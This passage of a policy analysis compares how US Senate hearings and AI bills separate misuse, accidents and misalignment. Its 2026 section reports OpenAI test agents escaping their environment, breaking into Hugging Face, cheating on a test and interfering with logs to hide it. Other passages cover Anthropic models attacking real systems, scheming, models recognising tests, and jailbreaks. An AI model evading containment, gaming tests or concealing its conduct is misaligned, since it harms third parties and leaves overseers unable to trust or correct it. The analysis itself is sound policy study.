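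Two other exchanges dealt with only one risk. Blumenthal noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested whether their models could copy themselves, and asked whether the law should require a way to terminate an AI system, which Microsoft called "safety brakes". Amodei agreed, adding that tests would sometimes wrongly find a system safe, so there had to be a way to recall or modify it afterwards. Both the danger and the proposed remedy concerned loss of control.

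The other exchange was about models that anyone can download. Blumenthal described a group that had adapted an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make sexual images of people without their consent. Amodei explained that a company running its own model can cut off an abusive user, but loses that power once it releases the model. Russell compared careless release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and said some liability should rest with the seller. Everyone was talking about misuse, and they discussed controlling release and making developers liable as remedies.

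Hawley's questions about chips shifted from misuse to dependence on foreign factories, which is a serious but different problem. Amodei had recommended securing the supply chain partly to keep AI away from "bad actors". Hawley asked whether to ban components made in China. Amodei suggested looking instead at where American products end up and who might steal a finished model, but Hawley turned to what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to chip production.

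### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023 the two senators published an outline for a law. Senator Blumenthal's office issued the text, which has five planks.

| Plank | Main requirements | Risk it could reduce | Danger named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Registration with an independent body, risk management, testing before deployment, incident reports | Any of the three, depending on the tests | None, though the body would monitor effects on jobs |
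| Liability | Enforcement by the new body, private lawsuits, no Section 230 protection | Misuse and accidents | Privacy and civil rights violations, sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, election interference |
| Export controls | Limits on sending models and hardware to adversaries and gross violators of human rights | Misuse by foreign states | Only the countries, not what they might do |
| Transparency | Disclosure of training data, accuracy and limitations; watermarks; a public incident database | Accidents, and misuse through deepfakes | Deepfakes, and AI failures that cause harm |
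| Consumers and children | Notice of AI decisions, human review, control over personal data, limits on generative AI for children | Mostly accidents | Adverse decisions about people |

The licensing plank is the broadest and least explicit. It would apply both to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and to models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which combines Altman's approach with Montgomery's. It requires testing but doesn't specify what the tests should look for. A regulator could test for deception or for help with pathogens, but could also comply by testing only for accuracy.

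The liability plank has the clearest purpose. It would directly prohibit only harms that people commit on purpose, and it would let victims sue "companies and perpetrators". Its general wording also covers a company whose system violates someone's rights by mistake. The export plank is less clear, since its heading pairs national security with international competition. A reader can infer that the senators feared military or repressive uses, but the text would equally support restrictions meant only to keep a commercial lead.

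At the July hearing, "safety brakes" meant the power to terminate a system that had got out of control, but in the framework's consumer plank the phrase means telling people that AI is making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review. Human review is a good remedy for a wrongly refused loan, but it would not stop a system that was copying itself. The plank introduces these measures with "including", so a drafter could have added a shutdown power later. Still, none of the five planks mentions a system that acts against the wishes of the people running it, although Blumenthal had warned of that in July. The two senators' 2025 bill defined this danger in far more detail.

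The subcommittee held its third hearing on 12 September. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the consultancy Tiber Creek Group, lists the hearing's topics as oversight, content authentication, children's safety, national security, jobs, and competition and intellectual property. Loss of control is not on the list, though it could have come up under oversight or national security.

### The December forum

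Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a separate series of meetings called AI Insight Forums. The one on 6 December 2023 was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", so misalignment was on its agenda.

In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, divided the ways that superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe into accidents, misuse and structural disruptions, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Like their earlier scheme, the statement put misalignment under accidents. Its example was a system that does not share human values and launches weapons, or refuses to launch them.

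Omaar compared the fears about AI with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but still thought that policymakers should prepare. Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, which would define human-level AI, develop tests for it and plan what to do if anyone built it. The institute would suit some of Omaar's own categories of risk better than others. In the example of misuse, an attacker tricks a language model into revealing how to design a pathogen. That model need not be anywhere near human-level, so the institute could work as intended and still give no warning.

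Janet Haven, executive director of the research institute Data & Society, argued in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) that policy should not focus primarily on hypothetical doomsday threats, because nobody can prove or disprove them. She said that legislators who tried to prevent nuclear war had known what the weapons did to people, but that there was no comparable evidence about AI. She also said that AI was already contributing to racially biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits.

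Haven argued that testing before deployment, impact assessments, human supervision and the option of not using AI would reduce present harms and help detect new ones, including AI that hijacks critical infrastructure. This argument is persuasive for accidents and partly for misuse, since, as Haven pointed out, researchers had learned about AI's ability to design poisons by testing for it. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because human supervisors are of limited use against a system that deceives them. The point about evidence was fair in December 2023, but the break-ins of 2026 have since weakened it.

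Haven distinguished alignment from misuse, which many senators had failed to do. A system can be perfectly aligned with the purposes of a malicious developer or government, and better alignment techniques would not solve that problem. Funding alignment research would therefore be a poor response to fears of misuse, and Haven urged Congress to ask whose values the systems should follow.

### Who testified, and what they took for granted

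Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is the fullest academic study of the series. It covers all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, including the later ones on journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach listed the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, writing memos about the ideas that witnesses and senators shared. Leach did not code passages as misuse, accidents or misalignment, so the study does not measure how often each came up.

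Leach found that participants shared three understandings, namely that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values and interests. Leach says industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators repeated them with fewer qualifications. Leach also argues that the promise of future benefits drew attention away from present harms. That seems right for AI's environmental harms but overstated for present harms in general, since senators spent much of their time in May and July 2023 on scams, privacy, children and artists' pay.

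The study also reports that the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but its totals are inconsistent. The text says that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", while the method section and the appendix give 21 witnesses. The appendix assigns eight of those 21 to the technology industry alone. Including three who also have a second affiliation, such as Marcus and Bengio, brings the total to 11, and including two listed as formerly in the industry brings it to 13. The industry's share is therefore between 38 and 62 percent, depending on whether witnesses with a second affiliation or only past ties to the industry are counted.

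Leach is most useful on the remedies that senators ruled out, such as a pause in AI development. A pause would have delayed dangerous capabilities whichever of the three risks they led to, but it got almost no discussion. Blumenthal said in July 2023 that he did not think one would happen, because companies were in a "gold rush", and went straight on to ask which countries were America's closest competitors. Bengio and Russell were both in front of him and had signed an open letter that year calling for a pause, but neither brought it up again. Senators did propose other limits on the companies. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted licences, and Graham wanted an agency that could put a company out of business. Leach therefore goes too far in taking Blumenthal's remark as a sign that belief in inevitability had closed off any attempt to slow AI down or limit the companies' power.

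## What happened when real AI break-ins came before the Senate in 2026?

In 2023, witnesses could offer senators little more than forecasts of serious misalignment. A real case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 September, Hawley, by then chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee, held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted against their developer's wishes, but the hearing also covered AI systems that build other AI systems and a person who used AI to attack a water utility.

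### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses when some of its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the figures that Chris Painter, president of the AI-testing nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), gave the senators. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

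The test environment had no direct internet access (Fortune, 2026), but the models found a way out. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), dates their attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July. The models had inferred that Hugging Face held the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, while OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more.

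The incident counts as misalignment because the agents used means that OpenAI did not want. Some security experts disagreed at first, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who said that the model had done what it was asked. That fairly describes the goal, since OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the problems, but not the means. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also testified, said that the agents knew their actions were outside the assigned task and went ahead anyway. His *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) gives no detailed evidence for this, but Painter's account supports it. Painter said that the agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. This closely resembles case C, in which the agent altered the log.

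Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* attributes the model's behavior to training that rewarded success at tasks, which led the model to pursue success in ways its creators had not intended. This explanation doesn't require the system to hate humans, and it matches one of the two routes to misalignment that Shah and colleagues describe.

The break-in was partly an accident. OpenAI meant to keep the agents inside the test environment, but the environment had a flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of such environments. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, trace the missed chances back to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The break-in also depended on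 the agents cheating by ignoring the limits of the task. Fixing either failure could have prevented it, although a sound environment would probably only have kept the cheating inside OpenAI.

### How companies and evaluators classified it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The classification affects the remedy, because a security problem calls for stronger barriers and better monitoring, while misalignment also calls for changes in how the company trains its models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A law that required tests only before release would not have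 applied to it.

Outside evaluators focused on the agents. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Kokotajlo told the senators that they had six days on OpenAI's premises and could examine only one of several incidents involving groups of rogue agents. IAPS called the attack the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish. It distinguished this from earlier cases, including a Chinese state-sponsored operation in November 2025, which was misuse.

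Anthropic had similar incidents, in which accident played a larger part. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four break-ins by its Claude models during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems they attacked were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, whereas Painter described days of concealment at OpenAI. An accurate description of the setting might have helped Anthropic's models, but if Kokotajlo is right, OpenAI's agents already knew that they had gone beyond their task.

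### What the witnesses described

The hearing's title could refer to attacks by AI agents acting on their own or by people using them. Five witnesses testified on a single panel, and together they covered both. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm spoke mainly about who should be liable, while the other four described dangers that differ in important ways.

Painter dealt with misalignment that had already happened. He described the break-in at Hugging Face as an offshoot of a much more ambitious goal that the agents had pursued. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. He therefore called for companies to disclose more about what their most capable models can do and about incidents involving them, according to *Senators Press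 for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Disclosure could have warned other companies and would give Congress a better idea of how often such incidents happen, though it would not have kept the agents in their test environment.

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety group Apollo Research, said that researchers already see scheming in current models, and he feared that future systems could become "competent schemers". According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Hobbhahn's main proposal was "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development. He also wanted monitoring that can prevent harmful actions, and records of a model's reasoning that people can read.

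These proposals address the danger better than a single test before release. Hobbhahn warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. An evaluator present during training and internal use has a better chance of seeing what a model does when it does not expect a test. Kokotajlo also gave reason to doubt test results, saying that the agents at OpenAI had apparently received some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations before the break-in.

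Hobbhahn's third proposal depends on models reasoning in readable language, which they may not continue to do. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already found that an OpenAI model's reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn said one could train other models to interpret it, but called that a brittle solution.

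Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, said that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they are trying to automate the rest of the research. He guessed that they had about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. He expected groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Humans would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, and would rely on those systems to explain what was going on.

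This danger combines misalignment with structural risk. Kokotajlo feared that misaligned systems would train their successors while people gradually lost the ability to notice. He also blamed a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which neither company can easily leave on its own. His two remedies correspond roughly to these two parts. The first was transparency, including giving outsiders incident logs and figures on how companies divide their computing power. The second was to cut the share of computing power that the two companies spend on AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10 percent, and to use the rest for safety research and serving customers. He said compliance could be checked because progress towards automated research at both companies should visibly slow.

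A limit on research computing is meant to delay more capable models, which would give people time to find out how to control them. It would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could still have run the same test with the same models.

Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers, described a case of misuse. A person had used an AI system to attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system identified a path towards the utility's operating equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on such systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". He proposed helping defenders through better legal authority for sharing information about attacks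 and a clearer federal contact for operators under attack. He also noted that many small and midsize US utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

| Witness | Danger | Risk | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | Agents cheated on a test, broke into another company and tried to hide the cheating | Misalignment | Public disclosure of capabilities and incidents |
| Hobbhahn | Models that deceive their developers | Misalignment, in the form of scheming | Embedded evaluators, monitoring, readable reasoning |
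| Kokotajlo | AI systems that build their successors with little supervision | Misalignment and structural risk | Disclosure to outsiders, less computing power for AI research |
| Gaudette | A person attacked a water utility with AI | Misuse | Information sharing, a clear federal contact for utilities |

Gaudette's remedies are more useful in the other cases than the remedies for those cases are in his. A utility that has changed its passwords is harder to break into whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway agent, and Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents without knowing what they were. But an evaluator who looks for deception inside OpenAI does little to protect a water utility from an attacker whose model follows instructions. It therefore made some sense to hear all four witnesses together, as long as senators remembered that a law aimed at developers' control of their own agents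 would leave most of Gaudette's problem unsolved.

### What the senators did with it

Hawley defined the problem mostly by its effects. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes his examples of AI products that crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank. Either could result from misuse, an accident or misalignment. He wanted to make companies pay for damage and to win support for a liability bill, so the difference seemed to matter less to him than the company's recklessness. LaCasse reports that Hawley was unsure whether AI would ever cause extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks attributed to AI agents, a description that covers both agents directed by criminals and agents that nobody directs.

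Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, kept closer to the evidence. He worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred, because companies may never report many of them. Painter's call for disclosure addresses that concern. Kim also argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. The day before, AI executives had signed a statement of safety values at the White House, and President Trump had called the statement "morally binding".

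Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, spoke about fraud and harm to children, then asked the witnesses about transparency and incident-reporting laws. Whether a reporting law would help with fraud depends on how it defines an incident. If companies had to report only cases in which their own agents broke out of a test, the reports would not cover fraud committed with a chatbot that was working as designed.

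Blumenthal used the hearing to promote a testing bill he had written with Hawley. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, other members of Congress had already put the shutdown power he raised in July 2023 into a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The argument about China

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, told the subcommittee that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". If the United States slowed its AI development and China did not, American companies could fall behind. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, agreed that the country should strengthen safeguards but wanted development to continue. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly told the hearing that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

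Peters and Ernst were describing a structural risk, in which each country takes chances because it expects the other to do so. That is a legitimate objection to remedies that slow development, but a weak one to most of what the witnesses had proposed. Kokotajlo's limit on research computing came closest to a pause, and he wanted to move the computing power to other uses, not switch it off. Disclosing incidents, keeping readable records and helping water utilities would hardly threaten the United States' lead. Ernst may have had other proposals in mind, since Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had recently announced a bill to pause advanced AI development.

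Scott had a different concern, that a hostile government would use AI against Americans, which is misuse. Better American AI might help defend against this, but only if Americans could control it. If a company's agents leave their test environment and break into other firms, a rapid advance by that company could add to the country's problems.

Gallego challenged the assumption behind these remarks. He asked whether China, which had severely restricted the internet and social media, would really "allow AI rogue agents to go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so closely. His question was useful because the others had conflated misuse with misalignment. China may well want powerful AI to use against its rivals, but it has no reason to want AI that disobeys the Chinese government. The United States and China could share an interest in preventing misalignment even while each worried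 about misuse by the other.

But Gallego's argument shows only that Beijing would want to control its agents, and OpenAI wanted that too. Training an AI system not to deceive its developers is a different skill from censoring a social network, so a government that censors well may be no better than anyone else at this training. LaCasse reports the idea that requiring American developers to devote less to self-improving AI might slow China's progress at the frontier as well. If so, Peters's dilemma is less severe than it looked.

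Unlike in July 2023, senators of both parties at least discussed the cost of slowing down.

### Letters to OpenAI and other meetings

Senators had written to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before the hearing. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026), Blumenthal sent a letter on 9 September, and Hawley opened an investigation with 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. Hawley asked about Hugging Face and other "incidents of AI models going rogue". Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) includes the company's answer, which mentioned improvements to both its security and its alignment practices. Altman did not attend the hearing. Hawley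 said Altman had declined, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

Ernst and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had sent an earlier letter to the national cyber director, the White House official in charge of cybersecurity policy, after Anthropic disclosed that a China-linked group had used its AI for hacking. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they asked whether the group had attacked targets in the United States and how the government would work with AI companies to limit such uses, which are sensible questions about misuse. Hawley and Van Hollen sent their requests to the developer, which is the place to look for the cause of misalignment. The senators' letters kept misuse and misalignment apart fairly well, perhaps because senators have to address a letter to someone who can answer it.

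At a Senate Commerce Committee meeting, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, brought up OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident the week before, and in the next sentence said that AI could design viruses, toxins and biological weapons. She went on to discuss the need for a strong federal testing system, according to remarks the committee published. The incident had nothing to do with biology, and no person had directed the attack. Cantwell used a case of misalignment to warn about a capability that matters mostly because people could misuse it. Her conclusion may still be sound, since a federal testing body could examine both dangers, provided it had a separate test for each.

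The press sometimes also linked the incident to human extinction. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* connected Hawley's inquiry to a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sanders made a similar connection when he arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September to discuss the incident and what he called the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* names Ajeya Cotra among the speakers. Cotra had worked on METR's investigation, so senators who attended could question someone who had examined the evidence.

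Before July, members of Congress had mostly talked about AI agents in other ways. When a House subcommittee discussed AI security on 4 June, the opening statement treated agents as "an entirely new attack surface", according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. The worry was that outsiders would exploit them, or that tools built on foreign models would be untrustworthy.

A House Oversight subcommittee had covered even more ground on 16 April, at a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, lists the members' concerns. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal employees were putting sensitive data into chatbots, which would be an accident. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic deepfakes, which are misuse. Yassamin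 Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and the energy AI consumes.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, raised a harder case when he worried that an AI system might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion. That would be misalignment if the developer had not wanted it, but a model deliberately trained to refuse would be working as designed. The company and the armed forces would then face Haven's question of whose values the model should follow.

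These members mostly did not conflate the risks. Each raised a separate concern, and they were not considering any remedy that could have suited one concern and failed another. The risks were less clearly separated when the discussion turned to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because of its apparent ability to hack major institutions. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of the think tank ITIF, did not think that AI would kill people, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Limiting a model to trusted customers is a reasonable protection against misuse, but it would not have protected against the break-in at Hugging Face three months later, because the model mainly responsible had no customers.

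## How do US bills define the danger they address?

At the September 2026 hearing, Blumenthal promoted a testing bill that he and Hawley had introduced a year before, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Its single definition covers almost every worry from the earlier hearings. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, are narrower. They cover a danger only if it arises in one of three listed ways and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. These definitions matter more than a muddled remark at a hearing because they determine which events a company must test for, plan for or report.

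### The long list in S. 2938

S. 2938 would create a programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely the largest AI systems are to produce an "adverse AI incident". An incident qualifies if it involves any item in the table below, or an attempt at one.

| Item in the definition | Closest risk | Doubtful point |
|---|---|---|
| A loss-of-control scenario | Misalignment | The wording also covers many accidents |
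| A risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government | Misuse | A criminal with no quarrel with the government may not count |
| A threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure | Any of the three | The cause is left open |
| A significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets | Mostly structural risk | The word "and" may mean that all three must suffer |
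| Scheming behavior | Misalignment | The system need not have a goal of its own |

The list has separate items for misuse and misalignment. The item on labor markets doesn't fit with the others, because a company that replaces its clerks with software that works perfectly may damage a labor market without any "incident" in the usual sense. The item probably reflects the concern of Blumenthal, who told the 2023 hearing that job losses were his biggest nightmare.

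Most of the conflation comes from the definition of a "loss-of-control scenario". An AI system meets it by doing any one of seven things:

- behaving contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviating from rules that its designers or operators set
- altering operating rules or safety constraints without permission
- operating beyond the scope that those people intended
- pursuing goals that they did not intend
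- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise" behaving unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Pursuing unintended goals and subverting a shutdown describe misalignment well, but operating beyond the intended scope does not. If a furniture shop's chatbot is meant only to answer questions about deliveries but helps a customer's child with algebra, that is a loss-of-control scenario on a literal reading, even though anyone at the shop could switch the chatbot off. A model that answers in English after being told to use French would also qualify.

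Only the last of the seven items mentions harm. A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" implies harm to humanity in the first six as well, but that reading would exclude an agent that disabled its own off switch and then did no damage, which would defeat much of the definition's purpose.

Misuse can also qualify as loss of control. Some users jailbreak a model, which means getting around its training to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbroken model deviates from its designers' rules, so case A, in which a person gets help with a pathogen, may meet the definition of a loss-of-control scenario even though the model did exactly what its user wanted. A search for hidden goals in such a model would find nothing. The weaponization item ought to cover case A but may miss it, because an amateur with a grudge against a former employer is not obviously an adversary of the US government.

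The definition of "scheming behavior" is narrower. It covers behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", which includes hiding true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. An ordinary fault would not meet it, because a fault has no aim to deceive. An agent that tried to disable its monitoring would count as both scheming and loss of control, which is a problem only if the totals for the two categories are added together, since the incident would then be counted twice.

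S. 2938 also defines AI as technology that works towards "human-defined objectives", which fits poorly in a bill about systems that pursue other goals. SB 53 avoids the problem by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives".

The broad definition in S. 2938 is less of a problem than it would be in a criminal statute. The bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day for staying out of the programme, but it attaches no penalty to an adverse incident. The definition mainly determines what the department studies, and a study of an unfamiliar danger can reasonably be broad. A system that strays harmlessly beyond its scope today may do something worse once it is more capable, and a narrow definition would leave the early signs unrecorded.

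This definition makes measurement difficult. The programme must collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents for each system it tests. Any large model will sometimes break an instruction, so the overall likelihood will be close to 100 percent for all of them, and Congress would learn nothing from that figure about weapons or deception. The department would therefore have to report on each item separately. The bill allows this, since it requires a report to each company that identifies the risks evaluated. It also requires the department's later recommendations to Congress to ensure "alignment between identified risks and regulatory responses", a match that senators mostly neglected in 2023.

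A long list of dangers can also attract support from people with different fears. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published a favourable commentary, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The commentary praises the bill for directing attention to loss of control, weaponization, threats to infrastructure and scheming, but its list of what the programme would evaluate omits the item on civil liberties, competition and jobs. A union could support the bill for that item and ignore the others. The commentary's main criticism of the bill's coverage is that it requires no disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally.

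The bill's definition of "artificial superintelligence" merges capability with danger. A system must match or exceed people at most tasks, work autonomously for long periods, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could get around human control. A system that outperformed everyone but could not modify itself would fall outside the definition, even if a hostile government were using it to design weapons.

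### Three routes in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

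- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same structure, thresholds and exceptions as California's text, much of it word for word, so its drafters almost certainly worked from that text or a common source. The exceptions cover information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

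The weapons route describes misuse, and evading control describes misalignment. The route for unsupervised conduct covers both. It includes a criminal who tells an agent to rob a bank and then leaves it unsupervised, as well as an agent that robs a bank when nobody wanted it to. This route depends on how closely a person supervised the model, regardless of who wanted the harm. That is a sensible basis for a law about developers' precautions, since investigators may not know at first who was behind an attack, as happened at Hugging Face. But regulators who later wanted to know whether criminals or models were the bigger problem would need each incident report to state the cause.

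None of the routes describes an accident, although California's legislature had accidents partly in mind. A finding at the start of SB 53 refers to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Hacking and biological attacks are malicious uses, so loss of control must be the example of a malfunction. A simple error by a model is also a malfunction, but the definition doesn't obviously cover it.

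The size thresholds keep biased loan decisions and wrong polling addresses out of a law meant for disasters, and they give companies a number to plan around. They also exclude damage that builds up through many small events. An unsupervised agent that defrauded a million people of $2,000 each would take $2 billion, but its developer could argue that each fraud was a separate incident below the threshold.

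The phrase "developer or user" also leaves unclear whose control should prevail when the two conflict. In a variant of John McGuire's example, a model that its developer had trained to refuse lethal military tasks would be evading its user's control while staying under its developer's.

### Crimes without a criminal mind

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind. A killing is murder only if the killer had a particular mental state, such as an intention to kill, and taking property is theft only if the taker meant to deprive the owner of it. The law does not recognise intentions in software. SB 53 therefore treats the software's conduct as if a human had engaged in it, and the FRONTIER Act treats it as if an individual had. Neither text specifies which mental state to assume that person had.

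A court could ignore state of mind and look only at conduct. Any lethal act by an unsupervised model would then count as murder, including a dosing error that killed a ward full of patients. This reading would cover accidents and make cases easy for prosecutors and regulators to prove. But it would make the choice of crimes almost pointless, because state of mind separates murder from a blameless mistake. A court could instead require real intention, but then no AI system would meet the test, and judges generally avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect.

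The more natural reading is to imagine a person in the system's position, with the same information and apparent aims, and ask which crime that person would have committed. Suppose an agent instructed to raise money threatens to delete a hospital's records unless the hospital pays. A person who did that would be guilty of extortion, and nobody has to prove that the agent has a mind. An engineer who honestly misread a gauge and blacked out a city would not be guilty of murder, even if patients died. A very careless engineer might be guilty of manslaughter, but manslaughter is not on the list. A plain malfunction therefore probably falls outside this route, even if it kills many people.

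By borrowing the definitions of existing crimes, legislators can separate accidents from misalignment without defining what a machine intends. But someone still has to establish what the system's apparent aims were. The best evidence would often be a record of its reasoning, and Hobbhahn warned the Senate that models may stop reasoning in language that people can read.

Recklessness makes accidents even harder to distinguish from crimes. In California, a person who knowingly endangers life, with conscious disregard for the danger, can be guilty of murder without wanting anyone to die. An AI model might fit that description if it predicted that its actions would cause a fatal blackout and carried on, but not if it predicted no danger. As systems get better at predicting the results of their actions, more of their failures will look like crimes under this test.

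Naming four crimes also makes the clause easier to apply, but the list has strange gaps, such as arson, sabotage and kidnapping. An agent could open a dam's gates to save on maintenance and destroy $2 billion of farmland without hurting anyone. That would be none of the four crimes, and it would not be a cyberattack if the operator had given the agent access to the gates, so a regulator would have to show that the agent evaded control. The FRONTIER Act has the further problem that its definition does not specify whose criminal law applies, and states define murder and theft differently.

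### What the FRONTIER Act changes

The FRONTIER Act differs from SB 53 in its wording on weapons and in its list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the government.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that is not publicly available, with cyber weapons added | Covers some hacking that a person directs |
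| Unauthorized access to model weights | An incident only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always an incident | Earlier warning of misuse |
| Loss of control | An incident only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always an incident | Earlier warning of misalignment, but more arguments about what counts |
| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | An incident if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke deception | The same | None |

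Adding cyber weapons closes a gap. California's SB 53 mentions AI-enabled hacking in its finding, but its definition does not cover a person who uses a model to write malicious code and then directs the attack. The weapons clause leaves out cyber weapons, and the clause on unsupervised conduct does not apply if a person is in charge. The attack on the water utility in Monterrey could therefore have fallen outside the definition, even if it had done enormous damage.

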